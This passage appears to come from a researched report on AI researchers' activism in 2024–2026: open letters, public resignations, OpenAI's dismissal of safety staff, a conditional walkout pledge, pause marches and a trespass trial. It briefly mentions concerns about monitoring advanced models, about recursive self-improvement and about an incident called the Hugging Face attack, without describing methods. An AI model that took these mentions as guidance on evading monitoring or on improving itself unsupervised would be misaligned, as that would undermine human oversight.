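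Rank-and-file employees were less well represented. Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reproduced, divided the number of first-evening signatures from each company by its LinkedIn headcount and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind. Those headcounts presumably include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, so the share of researchers who signed is probably a good deal higher, but the figures don't show that a majority of any company's workforce signed.

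It is also unclear how far the letter counts as dissent. Anthropic supported it outright. OpenAI said the world would probably need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help develop tools for doing so. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. A petition puts little pressure on an employer that helped write it, and this one was addressed to Washington and required nothing of any company. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, took a cynical view in September. He wrote that technology companies have a long history of announcing one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits.

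Still, many people thought signing carried some risk. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Nearly a quarter therefore withheld their names, even though some of their most senior colleagues had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid reporters or online abuse, or been concerned about a future employer rather than their current one.

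Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but thought it badly understated the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also disliked the phrase "security measures" because it suggests that ordinary precautions could contain a self-improving superintelligence. Zvi agreed with part of this but defended the letter's vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

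There is no clear sign that the vague wording persuaded the Trump administration. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". The employees had asked for tools to deal with that problem, so his objection is as much a reason to build them as to drop the idea of a pause.

In a February 2026 letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", Google and OpenAI employees petitioned their own leaders. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for what Anthropic had turned down. The employees asked their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing as well. They explained that a list of names could help because the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that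 "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

By Axios' early count in February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed, some anonymously. Google's parent company had nearly 200,000 employees, so the Google signers were fewer than one in a thousand. The comparison between the two letters is rough because they differ in subject as well as target, and signatures were still arriving when Axios counted. But people are probably less willing to sign a demand on their employer than a request their employer helped write.

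### Leaving in public

Researchers who resign no longer have to criticise their own employer, but they also lose their say in what the company does. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at the age of 75, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly. By the end of the month he had signed the extinction statement, as TIME (2023) reported, and he went on to give many interviews. His reputation and career were already made, so he had less to lose by leaving than most people in the field would.

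Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he thought the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence and not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what employees could publish. His doubts began before November 2023 and hardened that month, when the board fired Altman and soon rehired him, and three directors who focused on safety lost their seats.

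OpenAI's exit paperwork at the time required departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth by his own estimate. After Vox published the terms in May 2024, OpenAI backed down and promised not to take anyone's vested shares, so he apparently avoided the loss. He signed the "Right to Warn" letter the next month and has since worked on forecasts, including the scenario *AI 2027* and a later set of proposals called *Plan A*. When "Pacing the Frontier" came out, he published revised odds for the future that gave more weight to the careful outcomes, and he attributed the change largely to that day's news.

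Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because of concerns about credibility. He had led a team working on how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence, and he objected to increasingly tight limits on what he could publish. He also noticed that people dismissed urgent warnings from industry as hype, Fortune (2024) reported. Employees face a dilemma because outsiders suspect their warnings are marketing and are more inclined to believe them after they leave, when their knowledge starts to go out of date.

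Jacob Coxon avoided this by speaking on the day he left. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous amount of data and gains much of its ability, but ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him on television as a former safety researcher. The difference matters because people expect safety researchers to worry, whereas Coxon had helped build the systems he was warning about.

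In his resignation thread of September 2026, Coxon explained why he thought worried people stay. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that should not start from "a private company's Slack". He was more hopeful about agreements between American companies, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more feasible, though he thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He urged other researchers to stop putting their heads down because "it's happening anyway" and to "call for different conditions", but he did not tell them to resign.

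Within days, Solender quoted a House Democrat as wanting to "act with urgency" (*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). Coxon gave interviews to ABC and PBS. Julie Menin, the speaker of the New York City Council, then asked him to testify on 5 October, a month after he left his job, alongside representatives of big AI companies. The council was considering a package of AI safeguards (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026).

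Some of Coxon's former colleagues said much the same without leaving. Evan Hubinger backed him from inside Anthropic, writing that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Two days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed "for much longer". Pachocki has far more power over what OpenAI does next than Coxon had over Anthropic, but readers can fairly ask why he doesn't use it, a question Coxon no longer faces because he resigned.

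### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), though most reports call all three researchers.

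OpenAI announced that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but gave no specifics. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, the company said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

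The three published a four-page letter on 8 October and gave individual accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang wrote that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor advanced models. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

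They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's new Astra model. They worried more that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

Public information can't confirm either account. OpenAI accused the three of different offences, which is consistent with repeated misconduct, as OpenAI describes it, but also with a company looking for reasons to dismiss them. Some of the claims would be easy to check, such as whether Wang sent a request to the IT department and what Korbak told METR. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details about former employees, but as long as it does, outsiders have details only from the three, who have every reason to say they lost their jobs on principle.

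The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An OpenAI employee who deals with outside auditors has seen the auditors' main contact escorted from the building, with no public explanation of which rule was broken or how to avoid breaking it. The three wrote in their letter that current employees were "afraid to speak". That is their impression rather than a survey finding, but it is plausible.

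There are similar earlier cases. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says that he had warned the board about poor security, and that the company's stated reason for firing him was a document he had shared with outside researchers. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* (2024) relayed the story but cautioned that it was Aschenbrenner's version. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed plans for erotica on ChatGPT. The company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

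If there is a pattern, researchers seem to be safer sharing opinions than information. Pachocki and Hubinger have published alarming views under their own names, and hundreds of less famous people signed "Pacing the Frontier". Korbak, Balesni and Aschenbrenner ran into trouble over what they told or showed to outsiders. Every company has secrets it may reasonably protect, and some details of a frontier model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But auditors and legislators already have plenty of opinions from AI researchers, and they need information about what the models are doing.

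### Stopping work together

Coxon left alone, and Anthropic carried on. Someone who wants to slow the whole race has little reason to take the same risk unless others go too. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026, suggests a conditional pledge to address this. Each researcher would promise to "walk away from my work on AI model advancement" for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier company make the same pledge. The pledge resembles the conditional pause that marchers demand of companies, except that employees make the promise.

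The organisers would first ask researchers which version, if any, they might accept. A secure website would then collect pledges under real names and publish only the running totals, with the companies' names disguised. If every company reached N, the site would release the names and the stoppage would begin. "Walking away" could mean a sabbatical, unpaid leave, an unauthorised walkout or turning up and doing only safety work. The plan was modelled on the moratorium on mirror life, in which synthetic biologists who had pioneered a line of research agreed to halt it because they couldn't rule out a catastrophe.

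To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose three companies have 100 researchers each, N is 20, and K is three months.

| Company (invented) | Researchers | Pledges at first | Pledges later | Researcher-months lost in a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 35 | 35 | 105 |
| B | 100 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| C | 100 | 12 | 20 | 60 |

At first 71 people have pledged, but no one stops work because C is eight pledges short. Waiting for C protects the pledgers at A and B, who would otherwise risk their jobs while C pulled ahead. When eight more people at C sign, all 79 stop work. The companies lose 237 of the 900 researcher-months they would have had that quarter, or about 26 percent. If progress depends entirely on researchers' time, the stoppage delays the three companies by about 24 days on average. If half of progress comes from computing power and AI systems that keep running, the delay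 is about 12 days.

That is a small delay for 79 people to risk their careers over, so most of the value would have to come from the publicity. The stoppage also gives an advantage to Company C, whose researchers are least concerned, because it loses only 20 percent of its research time while Company A, with the most worried staff, loses 35 percent.

The pledge cannot take effect if no one signs at even one of the seven companies on the proposal's provisional list: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. This holds even if everyone at the other six has signed. xAI was conspicuously absent from "Pacing the Frontier", which required much less sacrifice from its signatories than a walkout would. Researchers in China may face government scrutiny as well as dismissal. Organisers could drop companies whose staff won't sign, but those companies would then keep working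 through the stoppage. A commenter on the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leaders, and that a year-long halt would therefore need xAI's staff to join.

Changing N doesn't solve the problem. If the organisers in the example had set N at 10, the original 71 pledges would have been enough. But some of those 71 might have signed only because a threshold of 20 meant more people would stop work with them. A higher N gives each person more protection but makes the stoppage less likely to start.

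Once the condition is met, the pledgers have to keep their word. The site would publish their names at that moment, so managers would know whom to call in. If ten of C's twenty pledgers think about their mortgages or visas and go to work as usual, the pledgers at A and B will have walked out because of a promise that C's staff did not keep, and nothing in the scheme can compel the ten to follow. The loose definition of walking away creates a milder version of the same problem, because someone who had already planned a long sabbatical could pledge without giving anything up.

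The site must also verify that pledgers work where they claim to, or a rival company or a prankster could fill the list with fake names. The obvious check is to send a message to a pledger's work email address, but her employer may be able to see it. The proposal offers no solution and expresses doubt that a risk-free one exists.

The author argued that the exercise would be useful even if it failed. Many pledges would impress governments more than another open letter, because the signatories would have offered to give something up. A small number would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. This second claim is too convenient, because a government that saw twelve pledges from a large company could conclude either that its researchers feared their managers or that they weren't very worried about AI.

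The commenter raised the worse possibility that progress depends more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would achieve little. The author replied that the companies still need their researchers, but conceded that the period in which a walkout could have a major effect "may be closing".

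## Do AI researchers take part in marches and rallies?

Joining a march is less demanding for a researcher than joining a walkout. It usually takes a Saturday afternoon and carries the risk of being photographed. At least five researchers have taken part in the main protests since 2023: a doctoral student, two professors, the president of a research non-profit and a former Anthropic employee. Four of them organised or spoke. It is harder to tell how many other researchers attended, because nobody counts marchers by profession, but the crowds have been small.

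### From Brussels to London

According to PauseAI's list of events, the group held its first protest at Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May 2023 and demanded a summit on pausing AI development. PauseAI has since acknowledged that only a handful of people came. At the time, Joep Meindertsma ran the movement from a chat server, while individual volunteers started groups in other countries by handing out flyers and writing to politicians.

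Holly Elmore founded the American branch of PauseAI, which is now a separate organisation, PauseAI US, with its own leaders. She held her first protest at Meta's San Francisco building to oppose the release of language models that anyone could use and modify. Her second, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven protests around the world before the Bletchley summit. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled worrying that the summit would shift its focus from safety to reassuring industry.

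Elmore's explanation for the low turnouts, reported in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, is that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If she is right, researchers are a poor group to build a march around.

PauseAI says it ran on less than $600,000 in its first three years and had groups in more than fifteen countries by mid-2026. It changed its leadership in December 2025, and Maxime Fournes is now chief executive. He worked in deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, for about ten years, then campaigned full-time without pay for two years.

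PauseAI's largest protest was the London march of 28 February 2026. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office through King's Cross to the offices of Google and Meta. They wanted the chief executives of the leading companies to say publicly that they would support a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. They also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had not even opened a consultation on a law.

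### San Francisco

Stop the AI Race grew out of a hunger strike. Michaël Trazzi had been to a small, brief PauseAI protest and found it frustrating. "If you actually want to pressure a company, this is not how", he told Transformer. Instead, he fasted outside Google DeepMind for a week in September 2025, asking its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to stopping if every other company stopped. In January 2026 Hassabis said he would be open to it, and Trazzi organised a one-day march to take the same request to three more chief executives.

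The marchers gathered at Anthropic at noon on Saturday 21 March, went on to OpenAI and xAI, and finished with food in Dolores Park. The second march was planned for 27 June but took place on 11 July. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026), a picture report for the local news site Mission Local, follows the second march from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A marching band took part.

The autumn protests were more mixed. On 17 September, marchers asked the mayor to declare an AI emergency during Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference. Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists had launched in August to press for federal legislation, organized the walkout of 20 October. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported about two dozen people at the San Francisco event, one of the rallies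 across 50 cities and college campuses.

On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI). The organisers' page, Ban RSI's *Their IPO. Our lives*, defined the ban broadly: "The next generation of AIs must not be put towards AI research." It quoted a statement to investors in Anthropic's prospectus that each version of Claude "assists in building the next". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Draws San Francisco Protest Over Human Control of AI* (2026), Anthropic defines RSI more narrowly, as an AI system independently creating a more advanced successor, and says it hasn't developed this. Its denial therefore doesn't cover the practice the protesters want banned. A law would have to choose between the definitions, and the protesters' version would prohibit much of how the company now works.

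### How many people came

Campbell (2026) reported "dozens" of people outside Anthropic at the March protest in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, while Futurism reported nearly 200. David Krueger, who spoke that day, described about fifty marchers celebrating in the park afterwards and about a hundred others in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, which makes about 150. His figure is probably the best of the three, since a speaker has no obvious reason to understate his own audience. Campbell may have seen the crowd before the latecomers arrived. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gave a range of "between a few dozen and a couple hundred".

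The other counts conflict less. Hunter's "hundreds" in July is consistent with the novelist Robin Sloan's "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). PauseAI's figure of 300 for London comes from an organiser, but a marcher with mixed feelings about the event also guessed 300, with a likely range of 200 to 500. In November, Mission Local's *Photos* (2026) and Kennedy and Lara's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) both reported more than 100 people. The news agency AFP reported "around a hundred" in Digital Journal's *'We don't want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

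| Date and place | Main demand | Attendance | Researchers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023, Brussels | A summit on pausing AI | PauseAI: a handful | None |
| 28 February 2026, London | Chief executives to back a pause in principle | PauseAI: more than 300 | Joseph Miller (organiser) |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Conditional pause | Campbell: dozens; Krueger: about 150; Futurism: nearly 200 | David Krueger, Will Fithian, Nate Soares (speakers) |
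| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | Conditional pause | Hunter: hundreds; Sloan: low hundreds | None |
| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | An AI emergency and a pause within the city | Unknown | Unknown |
| 20 October 2026, San Francisco and elsewhere | A freeze on development and federal rules | KQED: about two dozen in San Francisco | None |
| 19 November 2026, San Francisco | A ban on RSI | Kennedy and Lara: over 100; Digital Journal: around 100 | Krueger (speaker), Jacob Coxon |

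Protests against AI companies have not grown steadily. The largest crowd with a definite count was in February, and the San Francisco crowd in November was smaller than the one in July, despite Coxon's resignation and months of alarming news in between. Joseph Miller said in PauseAI's London press release, "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last," which may be true of PauseAI UK's own events.

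The day of the week partly explains the differences in turnout. The London march and both Stop the AI Race marches were on Saturdays, while the walkout was on a Tuesday and the November protest was on a wet Thursday morning. A hundred people on a working day may show more commitment than two hundred at a weekend. The walkout's supporters were also spread across many sites. If every site had matched San Francisco's two dozen, the national total would have been about 1,200, more than at any single march, though there is no reason to think San Francisco was typical.

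PauseAI called its London march the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI, and Trazzi called his San Francisco march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Krueger qualified Trazzi's claim, saying he imagined that people with other motives, such as opposition to data centres, had already held bigger ones.

### The researchers who came

Joseph Miller is the clearest case of a researcher running a protest. He leads PauseAI UK and is a doctoral student at Oxford in interpretability, which tries to explain how AI models produce their answers. This gives him some authority when he says that companies don't know how to make their systems safe, since researchers in his field are partly trying to find out how. He takes encouragement from the British campaign against slavery, which he told Transformer had changed the public's mind "very quickly". Like AI, slavery was deeply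 embedded in the economy, and it was very expensive to abolish. But Parliament did not ban the slave trade until 1807, twenty years after the abolitionists formed their committee, and most people who march for a pause in AI development do not think they have that long.

Krueger has been the most regular academic speaker, in March and again in November. He had already appeared twice before the Canadian parliament in 2026, and he wrote that his March speech, on "the lie of AI inevitability", was one of only three he had ever prepared word for word. He was more impressed by Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistics professor who had come straight from his son's birthday party. Fithian imagined telling the boy years later about the adults who protested so that he could grow up. Statistics is close to machine learning, but in Krueger's retelling, Fithian spoke mainly as a father and drew little on his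 expertise.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also spoke in March. According to Transformer, he and Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated mass persuasion as a distraction for decades before they turned to public outreach. Coxon joined the November crowd two months after resigning from Anthropic.

Several other people nearly qualify for this list. Trazzi spoke to Campbell of "me and other researchers", but his recent work has been organising protests and making videos about AI. Fournes has long experience of deep learning, which is not the same as a record of research. Stuart Russell met PauseAI in the week of the London march, and the press release quotes him at length, but neither fact shows that he marched. EconoTimes quoted Jeffrey Ladish, the director of the non-profit Palisade Research, in its story about the November protest but did not say he was there.

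No current employee of a frontier company is named as a participant in any of these events, though Futurism's account of the March protest mentions researchers and former technology workers. "Pacing the Frontier" came out less than three weeks after the July march, and within days the employees who had signed it outnumbered the London marchers by more than four to one. Employees are evidently more willing to sign a request for government tools than to protest outside their offices.

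An appeal that circulated before the July march urged employees who build AI systems to attend. It argued that they could say "I'm building them" and still ask for a slowdown, which a nurse or an artist could not, so the charge of hypocrisy was a reason to come. It acknowledged some risk of trouble with the personnel department and suggested that nervous employees agree to go only if colleagues went too. If ten of them went, it said, the story would be about employees marching rather than about one employee.

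The advice fits what is known about recruitment. Krueger noticed that virtually everyone who came in March knew someone else who was going, despite all the flyers, and he compared it to getting people to come and see your band. PauseAI cites a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, a dangerous American civil rights campaign. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and some experience of organising, rather than in how strongly they believed. So even if many AI researchers are alarmed, few may march until some of their colleagues have.

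Krueger also found that most of the March crowd thought AI was quite likely to go rogue and kill everyone, and that people with that view had mostly stayed away from PauseAI's protests. He wasn't sure what had brought them out, but guessed that it was the timing and the branding. Sloan was more definite, and said the reason for joining in July was the demand itself.

### Why pause only if the others do?

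The San Francisco marchers demanded a conditional pause. Stop The AI Race (2026) explained before the March protest that independent auditors would check that every company had stopped. The logic is easiest to see with two companies, A and B, and invented payoffs, where a higher number is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

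If both companies pause, neither loses its position and the danger recedes, so each gets 3. A company that races alone takes the lead but brings the danger closer for everyone, including itself, so it gets 2. If both race, they share the danger and neither gains much. Pausing alone is the worst outcome, because the company loses the business and still faces whatever its rival builds.

If B pauses, A does better by pausing (3 versus 2), and if B races, A does better by racing (1 versus 0). The situation is stable when both pause or both race, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Two companies can therefore keep racing indefinitely even though both would prefer to stop.

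Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgement, that B has really paused. Pausing is worth 3*p* to A, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above one half. This threshold rises with the market reward for racing alone. If that reward were 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to be two-thirds sure.

Verification works by raising *p*. Suppose B announces a pause and A thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it is genuine. Pausing is then worth 1.2 to A and racing 1.4, so A keeps training. If auditors with access to B's computing centres raise A's confidence to 90 percent, pausing is worth 2.7 and racing 1.9, so A stops, even though neither company has become more public-spirited.

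The actual demand covers more than two companies. Suppose A has six rivals that must all stop, and it is 90 percent confident that each one has. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six have stopped is only 53 percent. At 80 percent confidence in each, the chance falls to 26 percent. Auditors would have to be very good, and a single company that refused to admit them could undo the arrangement for everyone.

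Axios called the companies' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a less hopeful game. If the payoff for racing alone rises from 2 to 4, A does better by racing whatever B does. A chief executive in that position could promise to pause if the others did, but would still want to cheat once they had stopped. Auditors can help here too, by making cheating worth less than pausing honestly. If they catch a cheat with probability *q*, early enough that the others resume racing and everyone's payoff returns to 1, the expected payoff from cheating is 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*. That is less than the 3 from honest pausing when *q* is above one third. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts want a deal like nuclear arms control, which depends on the same kind of inspection.

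Which table is right matters a good deal, and chief executives' public statements suggest it is the first. According to Stop the AI Race, Dario Amodei told the Davos conference in January that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The Anthropic Institute, part of Amodei's company, went further in a passage quoted by Sloan, writing that if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier did so too.

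This is close to what the marchers want, and Sloan saw the spirit of their demand in it. But "expect" is weaker than a commitment, and the systems do not exist yet. A promise that requires nothing until everyone else has stopped should not raise a rival's *p* by much either. The marchers' demand would do more to remove an excuse. If every chief executive had publicly agreed to stop when the others did, none could keep blaming the others' unwillingness, and the debate would shift to who builds the verification. Stop The AI Race (2026) invited people to the second march with a question meant to get that agreement on record: "would you pause if every other major AI company in the world pauses?"

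The November protesters dropped the condition. They wanted the government to ban RSI, the companies to stop it voluntarily, or both, according to *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* (2026) by Raemon, who writes on the AI safety forum LessWrong. A government ban could bind every American developer at once, but if Anthropic alone stopped voluntarily, it would face the worst outcome in the table.

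Raemon credited Amodei with real convictions, had tried for years to judge Anthropic on its merits, and thought its strategy could conceivably still work. He understood from some employees that the plan was to build the most capable AI that people can still safely align, then use it to improve the world's position. But he doubted that any organisation could identify that limit and stop there. He wrote that founders are known for overestimating their own plans, and that this normally does little harm because a failed company may still achieve something useful.

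### Who should march together?

Campaigners who fear extinction are divided over whether to march with people who have other complaints about AI. PauseAI tried this in London, organising the march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against the harm that existing AI products do, and Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies. A spokesperson for Pull the Plug talked about politicians giving AI "the power to change our lives and hurt children".

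The marcher who estimated the crowd at 300 had never been to a protest before. This person expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise positive about AI, and so felt uncomfortable at the march. They enjoyed the walking and the chant about pausing AI "'cause we don't wanna die". But speakers attacked monopolies and complained about nuclear-powered data centres, some of the crowd wanted to "stop the slop", meaning AI-made content, and people chanted for "techbros" to go back to the basement. The marcher felt that general hostility to big technology companies had drowned out the talk of extinction, and would consider another PauseAI protest but probably not one with similar partners. Another participant estimated from the sign-ups that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's by about three to one.

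PauseAI and the doubtful marcher gave different accounts of how the day ended. After the march, people sat at tables to discuss their concerns. PauseAI wrote that those who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The marcher remembered extinction coming first in a long list of worries, and people at one table reporting that the only thing they could agree on was a way to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. Neither is an ideal source, because PauseAI was raising money when it published its version and the marcher mostly stopped listening after the report about the buttons.

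The main argument for a broad alliance is that it would bring more people to protests. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that rich technologists' talk of extinction was "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people to show up". He thought protests about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would draw those crowds, and that all these problems came from a few unaccountable companies gathering enormous power. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, called such issues "side roads" to the destination. Supporters of a broad alliance can also point to a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group.

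Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would lose sight of the concern that should be central to it. A moratorium on data centres can draw crowds without making superintelligence any safer. He thinks the movement's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer he feared that passionate people with a poor understanding of the situation would overwhelm the alliance, and gave arguments over data centres' water use as an example.

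Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, drew a comparison with climate campaigning, whose factions disagree about a great deal but are held together by the shared aim of limiting warming. She wasn't sure that people worried about AI could agree on such an aim. Their placards, at least, have converged on something like a slowdown. Irreplaceable wanted a freeze. *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* (Hendrix, 2026) describes demonstrators outside the Nasdaq exchange in New York on the day of Anthropic's listing, some of whom wanted a freeze too. These demonstrators came from climate, socialist and community groups, and their other signs called for stopping "tech oligarchs". It is doubtful that they would remain allies of the San Francisco protesters for long if AI turned out to be safe but made a few people extremely rich.

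Turnout does not settle the argument. The October walkout had the widest coalition and one of the smallest San Francisco crowds. In July a narrow demand drew hundreds, which McCoy had thought unlikely, but if Scott Alexander's estimate is right, about half of them came from the kind of groups that oppose data centres. Both of the year's largest marches brought the two camps together. Marchers in London had to accept a shared platform where each partner could air its own grievances, while Stop the AI Race built its march around a single request that people could support for different reasons.

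Participants' accounts suggest that a march's message mattered more to them than who else was marching. Sloan is not convinced that the danger is as great as the gloomiest campaigners believe, and he wrote that he would have stayed at home if the theme had been "AI BAD". The reluctant Londoner thought the speakers, rather than the other marchers, had set the tone. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that anyone may join for any reason as long as they support the group's proposed solutions.

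PauseAI has tried to build such limits into its structure. Its national groups must follow a common charter and use an approved message, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use its name. It has also refused to associate itself with general anti-AI feeling, although its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" deliberately starts from people's fears about employment. A founding director of its Australian branch estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances over AI. The branch's volunteers still try to keep extinction as the main message to politicians and journalists.

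## What happens when protesters break the law or stop eating?

Protesters who chain a company's doors shut may go to jail, and hunger strikers risk lasting damage to their health, so both take more risk than people who march. Few people have gone this far over AI, and hardly any of them are AI researchers. The researchers who sympathise have helped in lawful ways, such as speaking at a press conference or giving evidence in court.

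### Chaining the doors

Stop AI began blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices in October 2024. The blockade that led to a jail sentence took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, when the offices were closed. According to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, Guido Reichstadter locked a steel chain through the handles of the front door and sat down in front of it with others.

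OpenAI called the police. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property and could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*. The protesters refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain.

Reichstadter, his co-founder Sam Kirchner and a third member, Wynd Kaufmyn, faced misdemeanour charges over the blockades. None was an AI researcher. Kaufmyn came closest, having taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Kirchner was a former electrical engineering technician who had studied neuroscience. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Reichstadter had a long record of civil disobedience for other causes, and that in 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest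 against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

The defendants admitted blocking OpenAI's business and told KQED that they were going to court to publicise their cause. In November 2025 a member of their defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre. A court quashed the subpoena the next month. Reichstadter went back to OpenAI's offices in early December, apparently violating a judge's order, and the police put him in the county jail.

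### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. Kaufmyn faced up to a year in jail, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

Two AI researchers helped her. David Krueger spoke at her press conference on the steps of City Hall and urged people to take direct, non-violent action immediately. He said the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". A Stop AI spokeswoman described his organisation, Evitable, as loosely affiliated with the group. Stuart Russell testified at the trial as an expert witness.

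An expert can tell a jury that many researchers take the danger of extinction seriously, but it is much harder to show that chaining an office door makes extinction less likely, especially when the office is closed on a Saturday. The jury convicted Kaufmyn of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan said the judge then dismissed the business interference count over free speech concerns, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

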